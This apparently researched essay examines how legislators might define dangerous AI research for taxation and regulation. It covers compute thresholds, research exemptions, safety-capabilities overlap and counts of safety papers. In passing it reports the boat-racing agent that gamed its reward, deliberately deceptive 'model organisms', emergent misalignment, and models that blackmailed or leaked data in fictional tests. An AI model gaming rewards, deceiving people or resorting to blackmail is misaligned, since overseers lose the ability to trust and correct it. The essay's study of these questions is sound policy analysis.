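# The difficulty of defining dangerous AI research for taxation and regulation

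## What a tax or a regulation has to identify

Several governments regulate the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and some proposals would also license, cap or tax part of the research behind it. Each of these measures needs a legal definition of the activity it covers. Companies and universities must be able to tell in advance whether the measure applies to them, and officials must be able to check. Both are hard for AI research, because work that might lead to serious harm often looks like work that will not, and the same work can sometimes have both harmful and harmless results.

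Most of the research in question concerns models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting those numbers using data. Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, though statutes define the term more narrowly.

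### Why single out some research

The usual argument for intervening is that if the research went wrong, the harm would fall on people other than those who profit from it. Economists call such harm a negative externality, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives it as a reason for putting guardrails around AI development. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues that leading laboratories are under heavy pressure to outpace one another and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause.

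California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's use of a frontier model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (see the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The scenarios include a model that helps someone make a biological weapon and a model that evades its developer's control. Liability after the event is a weak deterrent against harm on this scale, because a company can lose no more than it owns and the public would bear the rest.

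AI research also produces benefits that researchers cannot charge for. A tax on all of it, even a corrective tax (which in theory equals the harm an activity does to others), would fall on much research that a government would rather subsidise. Legislators therefore have to identify the dangerous research, and they have to do it in advance because they want to act before the damage occurs. They cannot trace the damage back to its source, as they do with a polluted river.

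People in the field often divide AI research into capabilities research, which enables AI systems to do more, or to do the same things at lower cost, and safety research, which aims to make them less likely to cause serious harm. Some projects belong to both categories, which complicates taxing capabilities research while sparing safety research.

### Four things a law can attach to

A tax or regulation can apply to a use of AI, a trained model, a developer or a research project. The choice determines who has to comply and what an inspector examines.

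Laws on the use of AI are designed not to regulate research. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required impact assessments wherever an AI system had a material effect on someone's access to work, credit or other services. Its wording was so broad that an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because algorithms there decide who sees the advertisement. For frontier AI, the more serious problem is that laws on use apply only after a model has been trained. If training has left the model disposed to deceive people, its users can do little to detect this and may be the ones deceived.

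A law on models applies at an earlier stage, to the system that has the capability. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Critics object that constraining a general-purpose model blocks productive applications while preventing few harms. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, which maps the points at which a rule can intervene, finds many of these objections compelling.

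SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their duties on developers, but they identify developers by the models they train. In both states, a frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on the relevant research and development. They compare AI companies with banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because their products change quickly, and contrast both with drug makers, whose products regulators approve one at a time. They also point out that some dangers do not lie in any model. A foreign government might steal a badly guarded algorithm, or an unvetted employee might sabotage a safety system.

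The remaining candidate is the research project, which very little law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute contains one of the few attempts to define it. The definition is based on intention, and covers any activity intended to develop or train advanced models on extensive, diverse data "with the express or foreseeable aim" of broad ability comparable to human cognition or beyond it. But the statute uses this definition only to determine which spending counts towards the billion dollars, so a small group doing exactly the work it describes would owe nothing.

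The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act*, a federal bill that Congress has not passed, follows the same pattern. In the July 2026 text, catastrophic risk arises from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model", so the text covers the development of frontier models only.

Dangerous research is harder to identify than a training run or a company, largely because it is harder to measure. A training run has a size and a company has accounts, but a research project has no natural unit, and its most important property, what it will find, is unknown when it starts. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law and AI, notes that developers can estimate training compute before a run begins but generally cannot measure a model's capabilities until they have trained it. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that anyone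 could describe dangerous algorithms in advance well enough to regulate them, and they warn that publishing a description might reveal valuable secrets.

Legislators also have a principled reason to avoid regulating research. Recital 25 of the European Union's AI Act states that the Act should respect freedom of science and not undermine research. The Act therefore excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as most research and testing before a product reaches the market. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they engage in academic research.

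An exemption for research needs a definition of research just as much as a tax does. The AI Act treats "scientific" and "product-oriented" research differently but defines neither. Pistillo, in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025), draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction by scale and purpose. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and product-oriented research aims to develop a product or process. Applied to AI, this distinction would exempt small, contained experiments that do not aim to improve products or training methods. Pistillo recognizes that the analogy is weak because scientific research can also be very large, as it is at the Large Hadron Collider. REACH also does not rank the two criteria, so it is unclear how to classify a small project with a commercial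 purpose.

Wernick and Meding argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) that a researcher who posts a model online with a paper, as the major conferences encourage, may thereby place it on the market and lose the research exemption, even if the download is free. Whether this happens depends largely on what counts as "commercial activity", which is unsettled. The European Union left both research exclusions unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026.

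### Rules, standards and proxies

Nobody can measure danger directly, so a law usually relies on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the rule is about. *Legal Considerations* observes that training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

A rule that relies on a proxy can be over-inclusive, covering harmless cases, or under-inclusive, missing dangerous ones. Which of these it is depends on the rule's purpose. A ban on vehicles in a park, an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, needlessly excludes electric cars if its purpose is to keep out diesel fumes, and wrongly lets in portable speakers if its purpose is to stop loud music. The same ambiguity is central to AI legislation, because a legislature worried about engineered viruses needs a different list of dangerous research from one worried about models that escape human control. Over-inclusion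 burdens harmless work, and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that under-inclusion leaves risky systems outside a regime that exists to regulate them.

The alternative to a precise rule is a flexible standard. Frederick Schauer, another philosopher of law, contrasted "Speed Limit 55" with "drive safely". The speed limit forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers can obey it and police can enforce it. "Drive safely" states the purpose exactly, but people can still argue about whether a driver complied. Standards can work, as in American antitrust law, which grew from a statute that outlaws combinations "in restraint of trade". But they leave the hard decisions to courts and officials, and they suit taxes badly because a taxpayer has to calculate the amount owed.

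A precise rule can still fail to serve its purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, also from the Institute for Law and AI, calls this "governance misspecification", adapting a term from AI safety research. Engineers who cannot write down exactly what they want from an AI system often reward a measurable substitute. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming this would lead it to win races. It learned to circle endlessly through a cluster of bonuses, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the course. Similarly, a legal rule is misspecified when it relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose, either because someone drafted the rule carelessly or because the technology has changed since.

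The article's closest parallel to AI is the American export controls on supercomputers. The government wanted to keep powerful machines away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons, and it defined "supercomputer" by speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1991 the limit was 195. Commercial computers made abroad soon caught up, and the controls began to hurt American manufacturers without keeping much computing power from anyone. The Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000, about 436 times the 1991 limit.

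Meanwhile, engineers had learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Anyone with enough uncontrolled machines could now exceed any limit the US government set. Raising the limit had reduced over-inclusion for a while, but it could not solve the problem of clusters, because the speed of a single machine was no longer closely related to the computing power a country could assemble. The MTOPS rule still stayed in force until 2006.

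Cases like this show that the failure happens and how, but not how often, because the article's examples are illustrations and it makes no detailed comparison with rules for settled technologies. The article suggests that legislators write the purpose into the text, review the rule regularly and let an agency update it quickly, though it concedes that agencies often treat reviews as a formality and that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, is more sceptical of replacing a failed metric with a new one, because doing so treats each failure as an isolated fault when pressure to score well degrades metrics in general.

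### Six test projects

Six invented projects, each close to work that AI researchers really do, give a definition something to be right or wrong about.

The case legislators had in mind is a large company training a general-purpose model with well over 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. A definition that missed this case would be useless. But people may not know whether such a training run is dangerous until it is over.

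A small university group studies optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's numbers during training. Using eight chips, the group finds one that halves the computation needed for training. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for thirty days, the study takes about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly one twelve-thousandth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Once the method is public, any developer can use 10^26 FLOP to train a model that would previously have needed 2 × 10^26. By Pistillo's two criteria, the study is scientific in scale but product-oriented in purpose.

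Another team works on interpretability, which means tracing a model's internal computations to understand how it works. Pistillo tentatively gives this field as an example of scientific research, because it often has no immediate use in a product. The team set out to do safety research, but when it learns which parts of a model affect the model's performance, it also produces a capabilities result, because developers can remove the other parts to make the model smaller and cheaper to run.

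A safety laboratory may train a small model to misbehave so that it can check whether its detection methods work. Researchers call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and flies used in biology. Examples have included models with hidden objectives, which auditors try to uncover. The model is too weak to do much damage, but the project's description sounds alarming because its stated goal is to create a deceptive AI system.

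A start-up trains a modest model on the outputs of someone else's frontier model, a technique known as distillation. It discovers nothing new and spends little, but gains a good part of the larger model's ability. California's count of training compute includes the original run and later modifications to the same model. The start-up's model is new, and it is unclear whether the compute that produced its training data should count. Ball and Ramakrishnan include the treatment of such compute among the questions any compute-based law would have to answer.

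Finally, a biology company trains a very large model on protein sequences to design medicines. The model cannot hold a conversation or write software. Anderljung and colleagues left narrow models like this out of their definition of frontier AI, even where they could be dangerous, because they thought more targeted laws should deal with them. They cite an experiment in which researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules and it produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, did cover narrow biological models. It set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold for general-purpose models.

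## Why safety research and capabilities research overlap

A law that burdens capabilities research but not safety research needs a way to tell them apart. An official could classify projects by the researchers' intentions, methods, or findings, but each of these criteria misclassifies some real projects.

Intention doesn't reliably separate safety research from capabilities research, even though people usually define safety research by its purpose. Researchers can sincerely pursue safety and still produce a capabilities result, as the interpretability team among the six test projects does. An official would also have little evidence of intention beyond the researchers' own account, and anyone who would benefit from the safety label has a reason to claim it.

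An inspector can check a project's methods by reading its code and training records, but safety and capabilities researchers use the same techniques. For example, fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples) can teach a model to write better software, to refuse requests for help with weapons, or to lie.

The law is ultimately meant to regulate the results of research, but a licensing office has to decide before the research has produced any. A single result can also count as both safety and capabilities research. For example, a medical model that makes fewer factual errors is less likely to harm a patient and is also a better product.

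### Training on human feedback

The best-known example of the overlap is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers developed largely for alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people want. A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, which makes it good at continuing a document but unreliable at following a request. In RLHF, people first write good answers for the model to imitate. They then rank several of the model's own answers to the same request, and engineers train a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, engineers train the first model on new requests, reinforcing the answers that the second model scores highly.

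*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) presents OpenAI's application of the method to GPT-3 as progress on alignment. Human labellers compared the answers of the new models, called InstructGPT, with GPT-3's on requests like those OpenAI's customers sent. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion parameters, they preferred it about 85% of the time. Giving GPT-3 a few worked examples with each request reduced this to 71%.

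These figures measure preference, not knowledge or reasoning. The smaller model, with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, probably didn't know more than GPT-3, but it was better at using what it knew to do what the labellers asked. That is a large improvement for a company selling access to a model, and OpenAI used much the same method to make ChatGPT later that year. The AI safety researcher Owain Evans regards the usefulness of today's chatbots as a success for alignment techniques, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview with him.

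People still disagree about whether such work is safety research. Its defenders say that alignment concerns only how easily people can direct a system towards a goal, not what the system can do. Critics reply that people prefer clever assistants, so training a model on their preferences will tend to make it cleverer. They add that these preferences are mostly about business tasks, such as writing code and summarizing documents. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out both positions in *Safetywashing*. They concluded that such verbal arguments were a poor guide, so they took measurements instead.

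### The Safetywashing study

Ren and colleagues examined whether models do well on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The team collected scores for 26 chat models and 27 base models (models without the extra training that turns them into assistants) on twelve capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge.

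The scores form a table, *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The team rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark would not count for more just because its scores were more spread out. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then finds the direction in which the models differ most, which amounts to a weight for each benchmark. If *w*ⱼ is the weight of benchmark *j*, the capability score of model *i* is

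score*ᵢ* = Σⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ *w*ⱼ

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models and 78% among the base models, so a model that did well on one of the twelve benchmarks usually did well on the others. The chat models' scores ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B to −7.56 for a very small Qwen model.

For each safety benchmark, the team then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' safety scores and their capability scores, having first reversed any scale on which a lower number meant a safer model. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 100% if they are identical, around zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%, and pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%.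 The team treated anything below 40% as low. The results for chat models ranged widely:

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people like the model's answers | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Whether people like the model's answers | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoidance of common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
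| Answers that non-experts struggle to check | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Resistance to deliberately tricky text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Equal treatment in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resistance to computer-generated attacks on safeguards | GCG | −28.4% |
| Good conduct in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

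Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. These included both tests of human preference, which supports the critics of RLHF, at least on these tests. Training compute also correlated with TruthfulQA scores, at 83.1%. A developer could therefore raise many "safety" scores just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as safety progress. A subsidy for higher safety scores would pay for some of the research that a tax on capabilities was meant to discourage.

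The figure for WMDP is strongly negative because a model with less knowledge of weapons gets a higher safety score, and more capable models have more knowledge of almost everything. Sycophancy also got worse as capability increased. Greater capability therefore improved some safety properties and worsened others, and the study gives no reason to think that overall risk fell.

Small choices about measurement could reverse a finding. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, but another, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score adds the squared calibration error to a second term, which for a yes-or-no question is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of being right. If two models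 are perfectly calibrated, but one is right 95% of the time and the other 60%, both have a calibration error of zero. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.0475 and 0.24 because the first model is more accurate.

Ren and colleagues give three reasons why research is mislabelled as safety work. People assume that work by a well-known safety team is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their projects in whatever terms will appeal to funders. Tax relief for safety research would add another incentive to mislabel research.

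The study is less useful for classifying individual projects. A high correlation suggests that a property will improve anyway as models become more capable, so extra research on it may add little, but the property can still be important for safety. The correlation also describes a benchmark across a group of models, not the effect of a single project. A project that improved one model's truthfulness without making it better at anything else would be safety research on most definitions, even though TruthfulQA scores generally rise with capability. The study left out areas without well-established benchmarks, including transparency, so its results cannot settle the case of the interpretability team.

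### What later studies changed

By 2026, researchers were asking the same question about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with two tests of knowledge, MMLU and GPQA. Two years earlier, Ren and colleagues had examined GPQA as a safety benchmark, because its creators had offered it for research on supervising systems that know more than their supervisors.

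In R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether each is unsafe. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. The success rate on safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16, though it had been 0.85 for the first nine models the team tested. R-Judge's official score is also flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.690, a higher score than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

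The team also tested whether models would resort to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios. More capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 among 21 models. When the team expanded the set to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, and the data could not show whether the change was real. The team ran each model only once on each benchmark and describes its analyses as exploratory. Still, Wang and colleagues confirm the earlier finding that some safety scores track capability and others do not, and they add that whether a score does so can depend on how it is calculated and which models are tested. A government that approved certain benchmarks as measures of safety would have to keep checking them.

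*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than the much weaker GPT-2 because GPT-5 can help design a weapon. The knowledge of chemistry that makes this possible also makes GPT-5 a better chemistry tutor. Even with perfect measurements, whether a project that improves this knowledge counts as dangerous would depend partly on how a legislature weighs the two uses.

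### Safety research that a literal rule would forbid

Some safety researchers deliberately build the kind of model that a rule on dangerous AI would prohibit. Earlier experiments had shown that fine-tuning GPT-4o on intentionally insecure code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour et al., 2026) produced the same effect in other ways, including by reinforcement learning on reasoning models. Researchers at Anthropic have tested lie-detection methods on a varied set of deliberately dishonest models. They have also released an open-source replication of a model organism (a model deliberately given a flaw so that it can be studied) from an earlier auditing exercise.

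A law against training models to deceive people would cover much of this work. An exemption for safety research, like those in California's SB 27, could protect it, but officials would again have to judge the researchers' intentions.

A rule against using AI to improve AI would have a similar problem. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents devised and carried out extra training to correct faults such as deception and sycophancy in other models. According to Anthropic, the agents improved safety scores while preserving capability, and outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers. Their best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. This work is safety research in its aim and measured results, but it is also AI research done by AI, which several bills treat as a danger in itself. Anthropic acknowledges that the training may have damaged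 unmeasured abilities, and that its tests are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

### Attempts to count safety research

Perhaps experts can recognize safety research even if nobody can define it exactly. Attempts to count safety papers provide some evidence about this, because whoever does the counting has to decide which papers qualify.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, defines AI safety research as research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with minimal harmful side effects. This deliberately broad definition normally includes robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, and the monitoring and control of AI systems, but not general improvements in accuracy or efficiency. ETO's example of such an improvement is a new variant of the standard training procedure, which closely resembles the optimizer study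 among the six test projects. A paper is less likely to qualify if it relies heavily on better benchmark results to show its value. ETO acknowledges "room for reasonable disagreement" about the boundary.

ETO also measured how often researchers disagree about whether an article is relevant to AI safety. According to ETO's *Documentation*, its staff labelled 2,806 articles as relevant or not after reading their titles and abstracts. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of these articles, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since two people labelling articles by coin toss would agree on about half of them.

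ETO then used the labelled articles to develop an automatic classifier. On test articles, its precision was 73.1%, meaning that about 27 of every 100 articles it marked as safety research were not safety research according to the human labels. Its recall was 79.8%, so it missed about 20 of every 100 safety articles. ETO drew the labelled articles partly from sources likely to contain safety research, so the error rates may differ for AI research as a whole, where such work is much rarer.

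ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used this classifier and found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research.

The latest edition, ETO's *AI safety*, covers 2019 to 2024 and lists 11,829 articles with an American author, or 21% of the total. That implies a total of roughly 56,000 articles.

Narrower definitions of safety research produce much smaller counts. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They limited safety to work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and found 2,182 safety papers. Safety's share of papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. They describe their definitions as their main design decision, and the count depends on how they classify borderline cases. Interpretability counts as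 safety if it gives general insight into how models work, but explanations for people affected by an AI system's decisions count as ethics. Research on resistance to attack counts as safety for language models and as reliability for narrow image-recognition models.

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched twelve conferences for keywords and then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. They counted 2,874 papers as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. Their safety category is broader than Silva and Oduro's because it includes robustness and explainability.

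*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, reports 2,328 safety papers among 55,794 at three large conferences since 2019. Its share of safety papers for 2025, 6.1%, is close to Silva and Oduro's. But both counts used similar categories and language models made by DeepSeek, so the match is weak evidence that either is right. The post gives no error rate for its safety label.

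Of these counts, only ETO's comes with a measure of agreement between people. Silva and Oduro measured agreement between two language models. The models agreed on 98% of papers when deciding whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics, and on 85% when deciding whether that concern was central to the paper. Much of the 85% agreement was chance, so the models scored only 0.46 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

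A tax office or regulator would face a harder task than any of these researchers, who classified finished, public work, mostly from abstracts written with no tax bill at stake. An official would often have to classify a confidential project before it had produced anything, using a description written by the applicant.

### How much the overlap matters

One reply is that the overlap is a matter of degree, and many legal categories work despite having blurred edges. Removing a model's knowledge of how to make biological weapons is clearly safety research, and training a larger model to write better software is clearly capabilities research. The 98% agreement between Silva and Oduro's two models suggests that most AI papers are easy to recognize as something other than safety or ethics research. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that capability and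 safety improvements seem only partly correlated. It reports that fine-tuning aimed at safety made agents much less vulnerable than general gains in capability would predict.

The distinction in this reply is real, but it helps a legislator less than it might seem to. Interpretability makes up 35% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro found, and alignment training, the category closest to RLHF, makes up another 18%. Not every paper in these two areas makes models more capable, but together they account for more than half of the field, and an official could reasonably ask whether work in them counts as capabilities research. The disputed work also includes some of the most valuable, such as RLHF, an alignment method that helped turn language models into a mass-market product.

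The interpretability team's project could be classified differently at the start than at the end. When the team applies for an exemption, its aim is safety, and both ETO's definition and Silva and Oduro's would probably include its work. If the law classifies projects at the start, the team's later capabilities result is exempt too. If the law classifies them by their results, the team cannot know in advance whether it will owe tax, and it has a reason not to look for, or not to publish, findings that would make models more efficient.

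A safety laboratory may train a small model to deceive in order to test whether detection methods work. Only that purpose makes the project safety research, since its immediate aim is to create a deceptive model and, if it succeeds, it produces one. An official could check for evidence of the purpose, such as a plan for the tests and limits on who can use the model. A rule that applied only to models capable of serious harm would not cover this project, because the model is too weak, and officials would not need to assess anyone's intentions.

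## Training compute and company size as the legal test

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed frontier AI laws whose first test is the number of operations used to train a model, rather than the researcher's intent. The American laws add a test of the developer's revenue. Officials can check both figures against records, but the link between training compute and danger has weakened since legislators chose their thresholds.

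### Counting the operations

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, short strings of characters that in English average a little less than a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about four more, because the computer also has to work out how each parameter contributed to the model's error. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, the training compute *C* is therefore roughly

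*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a little under two thirds of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about a sixteenth of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

The formula is easy to misapply to "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while mistakenly counting all 671 billion gives 6 × 10^25, well above the European threshold.

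An inspector who doubts a developer's figures can instead estimate the compute by multiplying the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the rate assumed earlier for the university group's chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 chips for ninety days. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) allow either method, provided the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%.

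What belongs in the total is less clear. Developers now follow the main training run with long periods of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from those that score well. The formula leaves out this computation unless someone adds the extra tokens. California's law expressly includes reinforcement learning, and recital 111 of the EU's AI Act also counts the computation that produces synthetic training data.

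### What legislatures have enacted

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. The computation used for later modifications also counts, so a company can't stay below the threshold by counting only the main training run.

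Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that all frontier developers must publish a transparency report on each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of their affiliates, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and report to the state on the risks of using their models internally.

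New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing and exceeded 10^26 FLOP. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost floor and the distillation clause and adopted California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the run of 32,000 chips described above would cost about $140 million, so the cost floor would have made little difference at first. As computing became cheaper, it would have exempted more and more models.

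Illinois's SB 315 matches California's threshold. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None requires a licence to train a model.

The EU sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, but uses it only to presume that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that define the legal category. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission and can try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the presumption stands, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents.

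American and European law also differ on companies that modify someone else's model. The Commission's guidelines treat the modifier as the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the modifier can't find out how much compute went into a model with systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. California's test counts only the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a firm that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model does not become a frontier developer.

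Congress has not enacted an equivalent. The FRONTIER Act reached the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 and was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The July text has three tiers, and developers in higher tiers must also meet the requirements of the lower ones. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. A "large" developer must also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly independent audit. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "very large" developer must also retain a licensed verification organization with access to the developer's unredacted records.

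| Law or bill | Training compute | Company size for stricter duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million annual revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million annual revenue |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026, large | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI development spending in 36 months |
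| FRONTIER Act, July 2026, very large | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI development spending in 36 months |

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version, unlike the July one, does not override stronger state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, who led the July bill with Trahan, had not formally joined the revision by 4 December.

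### How a fixed threshold ages

The threshold of 10^26 FLOP comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for it. In February 2025, Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, became the first model to pass it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, projects roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold meant for a handful of exceptional systems would then cover many ordinary commercial products.

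Meanwhile, developers learn to do more with less compute. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. After three years, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^26 ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10^24. That is less compute than the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above requires. If 10^26 was the right threshold when Biden signed the order, then at this rate a developer could reach the same capability by late 2026 and stay below even the European threshold.

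A threefold annual gain is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time ran from five to fourteen months. This range matters to legislators because, after three years, performance that first required 10^26 FLOP would require about 1.7 × 10^25 at the slow end and 6.8 × 10^23 at the fast end.

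*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tries to identify where the gains came from. Gundlach and colleagues took the earlier work to imply a 22,000-fold improvement over the period, then removed well-known innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Together these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and a survey of others added less than another tenfold. Most of the remainder seems to come from one design change, the move from an older type of network to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If they are right, small developers have gained much less from better methods than the average suggests.

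Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reaches a very different figure. It estimates how little compute later models needed to match earlier ones on broad sets of benchmarks. The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, whereas benchmark scores also reflect better training data, extra training for particular skills, and distillation. Regulators care about what a model can do, which favours the benchmark approach, but developers can train for the benchmarks. A threefold gain is a reasonable planning assumption, but a law that relied on that exact figure would be fragile.

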